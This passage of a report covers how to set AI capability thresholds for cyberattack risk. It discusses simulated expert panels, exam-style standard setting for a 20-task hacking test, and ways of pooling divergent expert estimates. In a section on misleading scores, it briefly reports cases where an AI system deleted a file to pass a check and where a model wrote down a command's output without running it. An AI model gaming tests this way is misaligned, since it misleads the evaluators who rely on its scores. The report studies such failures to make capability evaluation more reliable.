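| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The panels were clearly using what they knew about the systems and the benchmark, because the correlation became weak or negative when the researchers hid the names of both. The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty, and the ranges they gave contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

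These tests are encouraging, but they mostly show that a language model can estimate how capable other AI systems are. A threshold depends on what criminals could do with those capabilities, which is harder to estimate.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore also compared simulated panels with three human ones. In a repeat of the Cybench pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. The two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6. The simulated panels' answers were thus within or close to the range of human disagreement, but this comparison can't establish whether Group A or Group B was right.

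In a repeat of SaferAI's ransomware study, the simulated panels were close to the human experts on probabilities but not on the numbers of attackers and attempts. Their estimates of ransom payments were also far too low. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Finding and correcting such a mistake in a human study would have meant contacting all the experts again.

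The third comparison used a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050, under strong warming, both simulated panels predicted about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. When the researchers added observations from after the original study, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by a further 11% to 28%, depending on the year and the amount of warming. The original study appeared before the models' training ended, so its results may have been in their training data, but the models did not simply repeat them.

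SaferAI's simulated panel consisted of five characters played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues used one round because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. In the ransomware scenario that human experts also assessed, the simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human ones. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

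The simulated experts also sometimes estimated a lower risk for a model that could solve harder exercises, even though their instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. A human specialist reviewed all their estimates for implausible values. Such a review would catch an absurd figure more easily than consistent underestimation, and eight of the nine scenarios have no human panel for comparison.

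The most serious objection to simulated panels is that all the experts share one model's errors. Lorenz and Fritz measured this in the ransomware study, and their results suggest that giving one model five job titles does not provide the range of experience of five people. In the first round, estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between characters played by the same model, and by 4.8 points between models playing the same character. After the mediator's summary, the gap between characters shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

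This greatly reduces the benefit of averaging. Suppose each simulated expert has a typical error of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.9. By the formula for shared errors given earlier, a panel of five has a typical error of 9.6 points, hardly better than a single expert. Because the panel's members would agree closely, the result would also look far more certain than it is.

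Running the panel on several companies' models would be a better test, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty. It would also avoid using a company's model to help judge how dangerous that model is. But the models may have learned from much of the same text, so they could still make the same mistakes. For now, simulated panels are best used to try out questions before a human panel meets, and to identify which of hundreds of estimates affect the result enough to justify the experts' time.

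## Turning expert judgments into a pass mark on a test

A testing team can't apply a panel's estimates to a new model until somebody ties them to a measurable result. The obvious choice is a test score, but somebody then has to decide which score. Exam boards that license professionals face the same problem. They call the solution standard setting, and they have used and criticised its main methods for decades.

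### The performance standard and the cut score

The measurement specialist Michael Kane distinguished the performance standard from the cut score, which people often confuse. The performance standard is the lowest level of performance that is adequate for some purpose. Cizek's *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* quotes Kane's description of it as "the conceptual version of the desired level of competence". The cut score is the point on a particular test that represents this level. For example, a board might decide that a newly qualified nurse must be able to give common drugs safely without supervision, and that 68 correct answers out of 100 are enough to show it. If the board switched to a harder test, the requirement would stay the same but the cut score would need to be lower. Ricker's *Setting Cut-Scores* (2006) describes setting the standard as making policy and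 setting the cut score as putting that policy into practice.

A capability threshold is a performance standard in this sense. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity describes what a model can do to reasonably hardened targets but gives no test score. The cut score is whatever score OpenAI's testers treat as a sign of that ability.

According to Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, there is no "true" cut score that even a perfect panel could discover. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, likewise call the choice a policy decision that is arbitrary, because nobody can prove it correct, but not capricious, because it has a rational basis. Pass marks on AI capability tests are less arbitrary in this sense. Once a body with a mandate has decided how much ability is too much, it is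 a question of fact whether a model that solves 14 of 20 tasks has that ability, even if the answer is expensive to find.

Exam boards divide the work much as the earlier sections recommend for AI. A panel, usually of 10 to 15 judges, meets for about two days and produces a provisional cut score. Policymakers can adjust the score before adopting it.

### Four methods

Most methods rely on an imaginary borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass. In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, judges predict how this candidate would do on each question:

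1. The judges agree on a description of what a borderline candidate can and can't do.
2. For each question, each judge imagines 100 such candidates and estimates how many would answer correctly.
3. The judges compare estimates. Those with the highest and lowest explain their reasons, and anyone may revise.
4. The organisers add up each judge's probabilities over all the questions, then average the totals over the judges.

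If judge *j* gives question *i* a probability $p_{ij}$, and there are *J* judges and *n* questions, the cut score is

$$C = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

Cizek gives the ratings of 13 judges on a ten-question test. The average rating was 72.6% in the first round and 73.8% in the second, so a candidate needed 8 correct answers to pass. The standard deviation of the judges' averages fell from 6.9 to 4.65 percentage points between rounds. The smaller spread may be a sign of progress, but Cizek warns that one dominant participant could also cause it.

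Angoff's original version was simpler. Judges only said whether the borderline candidate would answer each question correctly, and the number of yeses was the cut score. This can make the cut score badly wrong. If the borderline candidate has a 70% chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, a judge who says "yes" every time sets the cut score at 20, although the candidate would average 14 correct answers.

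The Bookmark method needs results from earlier test-takers, because the organisers first arrange the questions from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through them and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate stops being likely to answer correctly. The method's developers defined "likely" as a probability of at least 67%, though some boards use 50%. A statistical model then converts the bookmark into a score. In the simplest such model, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

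$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose 20 questions have difficulties from −1.9 to 1.9 in equal steps, and a judge places the bookmark after the thirteenth, whose difficulty is 0.5. Under the 50% rule, the borderline candidate has an ability of 0.5 and would score about 12. Under the 67% rule, the ability is about 1.2 and the score is about 14. Judges should place the bookmark earlier under the 67% rule, which would cancel the difference, but a judge with only a rough idea of what "likely" means may not.

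In the contrasting-groups method, judges who know real candidates' work, but not their scores, sort them into qualified and unqualified. The organisers then calculate the percentage of candidates at each score who are qualified and smooth out random variation. If passing an unqualified candidate is as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score is where half the candidates are qualified. If it is twice as bad, the cut score moves up to where 67% are qualified, and if it is three times as bad, to 75%. Zieky and Perie consider this the method with the strongest theoretical basis, and the only one that lets organisers estimate how often each kind of error will occur.

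Willem Hofstee's method is a compromise between what candidates should know and how many will fail. Judges name the lowest cut score they would accept even if everybody failed, and the highest they would accept even if everybody passed. They also name the lowest and highest acceptable failure rates. Suppose the average answers are 50% and 70% for the cut score, and 10% and 40% for the failure rate. The organisers plot two points, a 50% cut score with 40% failing and a 70% cut score with 10% failing, and join them with a line. They then plot the percentage of candidates who would actually fail at each possible cut score. If 25% of candidates score below 60%, the two lines cross at 60%, which becomes the cut score. If the lines don't cross, the method gives no answer.

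### An invented example with 20 tasks

For AI, the borderline candidate becomes a borderline model, which can be defined precisely using the earlier question about 100 companies. Suppose the body with a mandate decides that a model is too capable if it can steal the file from 10 or more of them. The borderline model is then one that can steal it from exactly 10.

Testers can't attack 100 realistic networks with every new model, but they have a quick test of 20 hacking tasks. Four judges estimate how likely the borderline model is to solve each task. A judge might give 0.95 for exploiting a well-known flaw in an old web server and 0.3 for combining three flaws that nobody has published. The judges' totals over the 20 tasks are 11, 13, 14 and 18, so the cut score is

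$$\frac{11 + 13 + 14 + 18}{4} = 14$$

The totals differ from 14 by −3, −1, 0 and 4. The squares of these differences add up to 26, which gives a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{26}{4 - 1}} \approx 2.9$$

and a standard error of 2.9 ÷ √4 ≈ 1.5. The standard error estimates how much the cut score would typically vary between panels of four drawn at random from the same pool of experts, which researchers can also check by repeating the exercise with a second panel. It assumes that the judges are independent. Ricker reports an objection from two researchers, MacCann and Stanley, that judges who have discussed their ratings no longer are. If these four had talked before giving their totals, 1.5 would probably be too low.

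A limited search of research preprints found no study that had used any of the four methods to set an AI capability threshold, though a company may have done so without publishing it. The closest match, *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025), compares language models' scores on certification exams with the pass marks for people, commonly 70% for one of the two exam bodies. Those pass marks came from judgments about people and were not chosen to identify dangerous models.

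### Why the operating line may be lower than the cut score

A company's operating line, the score at which it takes action, can differ from the panel's cut score. A cautious board raises the cut score on a pilot's licensing exam because passing an unqualified candidate is worse than failing a qualified one. In a test for dangerous abilities, the worse error is missing a model that has them, so a cautious body lowers the cut score.

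A pass mark of 14 would miss many borderline models by chance alone. By definition, a borderline model solves 14 tasks on average, so it will often solve fewer. The table assumes that this model has a 70% chance of solving each task and that the tasks are independent. It also shows a weaker model, which has a 40% chance of solving each task and solves 8 on average.

| Operating line | Chance that the borderline model reaches it | Chance that the weaker model reaches it |
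|---|---|---|
| 14 | 61% | 0.6% |
| 12 | 89% | 6% |
| 11 | 95% | 13% |
| 10 | 98% | 24% |

A body that wanted to catch a borderline model 95% of the time would set the pass mark at 11, but it would then flag the weaker model about once in eight tests instead of almost never.

The panel's own uncertainty lowers the line a little further. The borderline model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2.05, and the panel's standard error is about 1.5. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

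$$\sqrt{2.05^2 + 1.5^2} \approx 2.5$$

For 95% confidence, the line should be about 1.645 standard errors below 14, which is close to 10. This figure is rough because the standard error is estimated from only four judges.

Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do because their prompts are poor or they give it too few tools or too small a budget. A more patient attacker could do better. The budget alone made a large difference in the 32-step network attack described earlier. If the testers believe that an attacker could get the model to solve two more tasks, the line should drop by another two, to about 8. The weaker model would then reach it in more than half of its runs.

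Repeatedly lowering the pass mark to allow for errors soon makes a short test useless, so it is better to reduce the errors. Averaging four runs would halve the run-to-run error, and a larger budget would narrow the gap between what testers and attackers can achieve. Repeated runs don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, because any 20 tasks are only a sample of those the testers could have chosen. Adding more tasks would reduce that error.

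AI companies already use something similar. Shah and colleagues describe setting a pass condition that a model meets while it is still a "safety buffer" away from the capability threshold. The buffer is measured in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) or in months. It mainly protects against progress between tests, so a company would need it in addition to the allowances for error.

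Fabrey and colleagues accept measurement error and variation between panels as reasons to adjust a recommended cut score, provided the decision-makers have a clear rationale. In the AI case, the judges should recommend 14, and the body with a mandate should choose the margin. Publishing both numbers would let critics dispute the estimate without rejecting the margin.

### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

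Exam judges can draw on years of experience with candidates, but the evidence that they can picture a borderline one is mixed. Ricker cites one study in which their estimates were off by an average of only 0.03, and others in which judges predicted performance poorly. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education studied the Angoff method's use in a national test of American schoolchildren and called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to form a stable picture of a borderline pupil. Three years later, Cizek noted that researchers had hardly tested that claim.

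Judges on an AI panel have a harder task than exam judges, because none of them has ever worked with a model that has exactly the ability in question. Zieky and Perie recommend that exam judges rate the questions without data, then rate them again after seeing how candidates did. An AI panel could similarly look at how often several existing models solve each task, along with an estimate of how each would do against the 100 companies. Testers can also give the same model the same task 100 times, whereas an exam judge can only imagine 100 identical candidates. But judges who see what current models do may treat that as normal and set the cut score just above it.

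Models also fail on different tasks from people. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, warn that a capable model may fail some tests, and a weaker one pass some, for seemingly random reasons. Misleading variable names in code, for example, can greatly reduce a model's chance of success. Such unpredictability undermines the Bookmark method in particular, because it depends on a stable order of difficulty. Cybench orders its tasks by the fastest human team's time, and that order may not apply to models. Gekker and colleagues point out that in some code-breaking exercises the time mostly reflects how long a computer takes to try every key.

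The Angoff method is less sensitive to errors in the estimates, because overestimates on some tasks can offset underestimates on others. But the total can hide which tasks a model solved. Suppose the 20 tasks cover four stages of an attack, with five tasks per stage. A model that solves 5, 5, 4 and 0 tasks scores 14, although it can't do the last stage. Another that solves 3 at every stage scores 12 but might complete an attack. Exam boards deal with this by requiring a separate pass in each subject. But the result then depends on the least reliable part of the test, and five tasks give little information about a stage. Testers could at least report the score for each stage and look closely at any model that solves at least one task in every stage.

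Some high scores do not reflect the ability being tested. In one case that Gekker and colleagues describe, a system had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, returned nothing, and scored almost perfectly. In another, a model had evidently seen the exercise in training and wrote down the correct result of a command without running it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that a high benchmark score may partly reflect leaked test material. On a safety test, such errors usually produce false alarms, which are the less serious mistake, but a company that suspects leaks will find it easier to dismiss a true alarm too.

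Tests of AI also go out of date much faster than exams. According to Fabrey and colleagues, certification bodies generally review their pass marks about every five years. GPT-4o scored 12.5% on Cybench, and less than a year and a half later Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored at least 55%. When a board writes a new version of an exam, it usually uses a statistical procedure called equating instead of convening a new panel. Equating compares candidates' results on the two versions to find the score on the new one that matches the old pass mark. Fabrey and colleagues cite a study in which equating with as few as 25 candidates kept the pass mark steadier than a new panel did. AI testers could do this fairly cheaply by giving both versions to the same older models. They would need to start before every model of interest gets full marks on the old test, because full marks don't show how much better one model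 is than another.

Even with these repairs, a score does not measure harm. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states that a score is meaningful only as far as the tasks represent the subject, and that it shows performance rather than underlying competence. Certification bodies connect their exams to the work by first studying what people in the profession do. The equivalent for AI is a threat model that identifies which abilities an attacker lacks. If the 20 tasks leave out one of these abilities, such as deceiving an employee, the panel will set the cut score on the wrong test, even if its judgments are perfect.

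Hofstee's method is the least suited to AI thresholds. A failure rate is meaningful when candidates resemble last year's candidates, but the set of AI models changes with each release. A company that used the method would also decide in advance how many of its products may need extra safeguards. The underlying idea is still useful as a check. If a proposed cut score would have flagged models that the public has used freely for years without the harm in question, the panel should recheck its estimates.

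### What contrasting groups would need

The contrasting-groups method would avoid imaginary models, but it needs a way to classify models as dangerous or not that doesn't depend on the test. Fabrey and colleagues say certification bodies rarely use the method mainly because they lack such an independent criterion. In cybersecurity, realistic attacks on simulated networks could provide one. Specialists would watch each model's attempts and decide whether it has the ability, without knowing its score on the 20 tasks or, ideally, which company made it. After finding the cut score, testers could use the quick test for later models. In biology, the criterion would have to come from laboratory trials with people, which take too long to run on many models.

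Invented results show how the line would follow from the costs of error:

| Score on the 20 tasks | Models that specialists judge to have the ability |
|---|---|
| 6–8 | 5% |
| 9–11 | 25% |
| 12–14 | 50% |
| 15–17 | 80% |

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad, the line belongs at about 13, where half of the models have the ability. If a missed danger is three times as bad, the line drops to about 10, where a quarter of the models have it. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad, the line drops to about 7, where 5% have it. These shares come from the formula for inductive risk given earlier, *F* / (*F* + *M*).

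The small number of models is a serious obstacle. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 candidates in each group as a reasonable goal, but there may not be 100 distinct models with a dangerous ability until long after the pass mark is needed. Testers could add smaller versions, copies saved during training, and the same model with different tools, but these share strengths and weaknesses, so ten versions of one model provide much less information than ten separate models.

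A related procedure, the Body of Work method, needs less material. Judges read everything a candidate wrote in the test and place it as a whole in a category. They start with the work of about 30 candidates across the full range of scores to find roughly where their verdicts change, then read 20 to 30 more from that part of the range. For AI, they would read records of models' attempts. The method seems the most promising option for cybersecurity, because judges see real work and a few models can produce many records. But a single attempt may run to 100 million tokens, too many to read, so judges would depend on summaries, and whoever wrote the summaries could influence the verdict.

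### Agreeing on the threshold before the test

Whichever method a panel uses, Gekker and colleagues argue that a capability threshold needs three properties. It should be reasonably convenient to measure. It should correspond closely to the threat, so there is good reason to think a model above it makes the harm more likely. And it should be easy to resolve, meaning experts who look at the results can agree on whether the model has crossed it. Their example concerns insiders who might sabotage critical infrastructure. A model crosses the threshold if it can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time, and testers can check this against the security products the infrastructure uses.

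A cut score of 14 has the first and third properties, but it has the second only if the tasks are well chosen and the judges are right about the borderline model. An organisation could easily be satisfied with a threshold that is simple to apply and overlook that nobody has shown that it is in the right place.

Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle disagreements while designing the test rather than when the results arrive. Once there are results, a dispute about what a score means is also about a particular model, and perhaps about its release date. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, similarly asks companies to state which scores would indicate that an ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before or after running the test.

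According to the standard, the strongest thresholds use two scores, one that rules an ability in with high confidence and another that rules it out. In the 20-task example, a body might rule the ability out below 11, since a borderline model scores that low in only about 5% of runs. It might rule the ability in at 18 or above, which a borderline model reaches in fewer than 4% of runs. These figures don't account for the panel's error or any hidden ability. Accounting for either would lower the score below which the ability is ruled out. Scores from 11 to 17 would lead to further tests, much as Ricker suggests retesting exam candidates who fall in a "region of indecision" around the cut score.

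That region covers seven of the 21 possible scores, and the models for which a decision is most needed are likely to score within it. With 80 similar tasks, the region would be about half as wide relative to the length of the test, but each judge would have to estimate 80 probabilities instead of 20.

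## Combining answers when experts disagree

In the invented example with 20 tasks, the four judges' totals ranged from 11 to 18, and the cut score was their average, 14. Using the median would have changed it only slightly, to 13.5. But sometimes the pooling rule, the formula that combines several answers into one, determines whether a model crosses a threshold. The choice of rule matters most when a panel estimates the chance of something rare or splits into two camps.

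### Four pooling rules

Suppose *n* experts give probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$. The arithmetic mean is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the average of their probabilities is the overall chance of the event. However, one extreme answer can move the average a long way.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, or halfway between the middle two if *n* is even. An expert at the top of the range can go from 80% to 99% without changing it. The trimmed mean is a compromise that drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest answers and averages the rest. With the answers in ascending order as $p_{(1)}$ to $p_{(n)}$, it is

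$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_{(i)}$$

The fourth rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3. The geometric mean of the odds is

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

and the pooled probability is *o* / (1 + *o*). If any expert answers 0%, the pooled answer is 0% whatever the others say, so organisers who use this rule have to ask for a small number instead.

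The geometric mean of odds is convenient when new evidence arrives. Suppose one expert says 10% and another 90%, and both agree that a test result doubles the odds. The pooled answer then rises from 50% to 67%, whether the organisers pool the answers before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, it rises to 67% if they pool first but only to 56% if each expert updates first. A company that uses the arithmetic mean should therefore keep the individual answers and update each one.

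For rare events, different rules for combining answers can give results that differ several-fold. If four experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and a fifth puts it at 20%, the mean is 4.8%, the geometric mean of odds gives 1.9%, and the median and the trimmed mean are both 1%. Only the mean exceeds a limit of 3%. Ignoring the fifth expert is sensible if that expert misread the question, but dangerous if they know something the others don't.

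When experts give ranges, organisers often average the lower ends and the upper ends separately. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this a severe mistake. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averages give a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. It is better to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value, which here produces a range of about 0 to 11.

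Averaging experts' best guesses can also give an inaccurate estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, and the true number was 200. Combining the experts' full probability distributions gave a median close to 200.

### The Cybench estimates under each rule

The experts in the Cybench pilot estimated a criminal group's chance of creating working malware with a model that could solve exercises up to a given difficulty. Murray and colleagues published the individual answers and drew a curve through the averages, but did not calculate a threshold. This report's own calculation, below, applies each pooling rule to the five final estimates for each of the three hardest exercises. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates.

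| Fastest human solution | Final estimates (%) | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 minutes | 40, 32, 45, 30, 30 | 35.4% | 32% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| 244 minutes | 60, 55, 60, 33, 33 | 48.2% | 55% | 49.3% | 48.0% |
| 330 minutes | 70, 70, 75, 38, 38 | 58.2% | 70% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Time at which success reaches 50% | | 260 minutes | 218 minutes | 250 minutes | 260 minutes |

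Suppose the body with a mandate requires stronger safeguards once the chance of success reaches 50%. If the estimates rise in a straight line between exercises, the mean reaches 50% at

$$244 + \frac{50 - 48.2}{58.2 - 48.2}\times(330 - 244) \approx 260 \text{ minutes}$$

and the median at

$$123 + \frac{50 - 32}{55 - 32}\times(244 - 123) \approx 218 \text{ minutes}$$

A model that reliably solves exercises of up to 240 minutes would therefore need stronger safeguards under the median but not under the other three rules, even though the experts, evidence and tolerance are the same. An organiser who chose the rule after seeing these figures could determine the result, so organisers should fix the rule before the first round.

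The median can be the least stable of the four methods when a panel is divided, although people often choose it for its robustness. Group A supplied the first three estimates in each row and Group B supplied the last two, so the median always came from Group A. If one of the experts who answered 70% for the hardest exercise had shared Group B's view and answered 38%, the mean would have fallen from 58.2% to 51.8%, but the median would have fallen from 70% to 38%. The mean is the better default for a panel this small and divided.

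### Weighting experts by their performance

All four rules count every expert equally. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed an alternative, the classical model, in the late 1980s. It weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, which are questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) describes it as a generalisation of earlier "opinion pools", which combined experts' predictions with adjustable weights.

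1. For each calibration question, an expert gives three values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
2. The organisers count how often the truth falls into each of the four intervals that these values create. Over many questions, the shares for a well-calibrated expert should be close to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
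3. They calculate the expert's statistical accuracy, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would have missed these shares by at least as much.
4. They also score informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. An expert whose accuracy is below a cut-off gets no weight, and the organisers choose the cut-off that gives the pooled answer the best score.

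The third step uses the statistic

$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

where *N* is the number of questions, $s_k$ the share of true values in interval *k*, and $p_k$ the expected share. The organisers compare *T* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

This system sharply reduces the weight given to overconfident experts. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, five true values fall in each of the two middle intervals, which gives an accuracy of 0.55. For the second, the four intervals contain three, two, two and three true values, so six of the ten fall outside a range that should contain 90% of them, and the accuracy is about 0.002. Even if the second expert is twice as informative, the first gets more than 99% of the weight.

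### Does performance weighting beat equal weights?

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that in early tests the classical model outscored equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but objects that the researchers used the same questions and formula both to set the weights and to judge them.

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the calibration questions and judges them on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) used about 80% of the questions to set the weights and found that performance weighting had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and his co-authors later enlarged the set to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored better in 42. The gain came from narrower ranges, since average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights.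 This may be a poor trade for a capability threshold, because a decision-maker who wants to know how bad things could get may prefer wider ranges that contain the truth slightly more often.

Best guesses improved too, though most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them properly, rather than from weighting experts by performance. A simple average of the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times as far from the truth as the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as far as the median of the equally weighted distribution. Any panel can collect ranges and pool them with equal weights without asking calibration questions.

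Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. As Colson and Cooke recount, Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this method is biased against performance weighting, because leaving out a question gives more weight to the experts who did badly on it, and the weights are then tested on that same question. They have a point, but Cooke invented performance weighting and co-wrote the two most favourable reviews.

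Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better or just luckier. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each artificial expert a random mixture of the panel's answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy would be higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It was higher in 20. This is good evidence that the differences are real, but it doesn't show that ten questions are enough to find the better experts.

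Critics doubt that weights based on experts' answers to calibration questions are reliable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. The weights can also depend heavily on which questions the organisers choose. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0% to 100%.

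Related questions make this worse. If ten questions concern the same AI model and it turns out to be unexpectedly capable, every expert may miss all ten in the same direction. In simulations, Calleo (2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*) found that the standard score can reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should reject 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in Cooke and colleagues' studies failed the accuracy test, and some of them may have failed because the questions were related.

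### Calibration questions for AI dangers

Good calibration questions resemble the questions the panel has to answer. For a capability threshold, they would be about how often people with a given model succeeded in real attacks, but there are few such cases with known outcomes. Murray and colleagues note that attackers' methods and AI models are changing at the same time, so even a clear rise in attacks is hard to attribute to a particular level of ability. In biology, the absence of recent attacks gives an upper limit on the past rate but does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. Organisers have four main substitutes for questions about real attacks.

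The first is near-term forecasts. Murray and colleagues propose recording predictions in advance about trials that measure how much a model helps people, which they consider perhaps the least noisy check available. One of their risk models also predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, a type of ransomware attack will increase enough for security companies to notice. These forecasts test the right skill, which is judging what a model lets people do. But trials are slow, and several results from one trial aren't independent questions. A panel could more easily use the forecasts to improve its next round than to weight experts' answers in the current one.

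Questions from adjacent fields are easier to find. Cyber experts could estimate how many employees clicked on a link in an unpublished phishing exercise, and biologists could estimate how many students completed a laboratory procedure on the first attempt. Cooke and colleagues advise starting from the experiment that would answer the panel's real question, because it often suggests similar measurements that someone has made but not published. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow on such questions will probably be overconfident about AI as well. But an expert who knows how often students spoil a cell culture may not know how much a model would help them. These questions are therefore better for training experts than for deciding whose view of AI should count.

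Peer assessment is easy to run but a poor basis for weighting, since the ratings in Burgman and colleagues' workshops barely correlated with accuracy. Equal weights ignore real differences in skill, but they avoid giving nearly all the weight to someone who was lucky on ten questions. They are also easier to explain, and Baret and colleagues warn that performance weighting may alienate experts. For now, equal weights are the sensible default. Organisers who have enough calibration data can publish a performance-weighted result beside the equally weighted one, so that readers can see whether the weights would change the decision.

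When a panel is divided, performance weights can also appear to settle a dispute that is unrelated to what they measure. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, one version of the classical model gave all the weight to a single expert. If that had happened in the Cybench pilot, one camp's theory would have disappeared from the result because its supporters were worse at estimating, for example, the results of phishing exercises.

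### When experts form two camps

Averaging works best when experts share a theory and make different mistakes, because some of the errors cancel out. In the Cybench pilot, the experts had different theories about what success in an exercise shows. For the hardest exercise, Group A gave estimates of 70–75% and the other group gave 38%. Nobody on the panel believed the mean of 58.2%. It could still be a reasonable probability to bet on if there is a 60% chance that Group A's theory is right, but the 60% comes only from three of the five remaining experts being in Group A.

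Organisers should at least report the spread of answers. When experts fall into two camps, the standard deviation is a poor way to do this. For the hardest exercise it is about 19 percentage points, and "58%, give or take 19" would lead readers to think that most answers were near 58%. With five experts, organisers can easily print every answer. For larger panels, Baret and colleagues suggest giving two or three estimates if there are distinct schools of thought.

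The organisers can also keep the two camps' estimates separate all the way to the decision. SaferAI's simulation already does this, because each run uses a single expert's estimates. Suppose 100 attacks a year reach the malware stage, each success costs $10 million, and 25% succeed without a model. A model that can solve the hardest exercise would then add about $467 million of harm a year by Group A's average, $130 million by Group B's, and $332 million by the overall mean. If a safeguard would prevent all the added harm and costs $100 million a year, both camps should support it without having to settle their dispute. If it costs $300 million, only Group A should. The mean also favours the safeguard at that price, but a decision-maker who saw only the mean would not know that the answer depended on which theory was right.

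Another option is to act on the more cautious camp's estimate. Murray and colleagues call Group B's figures a "conservative lower bound", meaning that Group B was careful not to overstate how much models help. For safety, though, the cautious camp is Group A, because its estimates lead to earlier safeguards. Following Group A makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm, which is a judgment for the body with a mandate. But the rule must apply to a camp with a stated theory, not to whichever expert gives the highest number. Otherwise larger panels would produce stricter thresholds just because they have more members. If each expert independently has a 10% chance of greatly overestimating the risk, the chance that at least one does is 41% on a panel of five and 88% on a panel of twenty.

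When there is time, the best response is to find a test for which the two theories predict different results. Murray and colleagues also suggest studying why experts disagree about what the exercises show. Suppose 20 teams with the skills of ordinary criminals use a model that can solve the hardest exercise to try to create malware that works in a realistic copy of a company network. A 70% success rate would mean about 14 successes, and a 38% rate would mean seven or eight. Fourteen successes would be about 66 times as likely at the 70% rate as at the 38% rate. Eleven successes would hardly favour either rate, and the organisers would need more teams.

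Two models completed a 32-step network attack in 2026, which weakens Group B's argument about isolated puzzles but not its doubts about how skilled criminals are at using models. In a second round, the organizers could ask Group B how much this result changes its estimates.

### Consensus and majority votes

Some organisers would rather have the experts agree on an answer than combine their answers with a formula. Discussion can correct misunderstandings that no formula would detect, and Baret and colleagues point out that participants can defer to whoever knows most about a particular issue. The OECD team also had good reason to seek agreement because what AI can do today can, in principle, be known. Governments can also act more easily on one agreed answer than on two competing ones.

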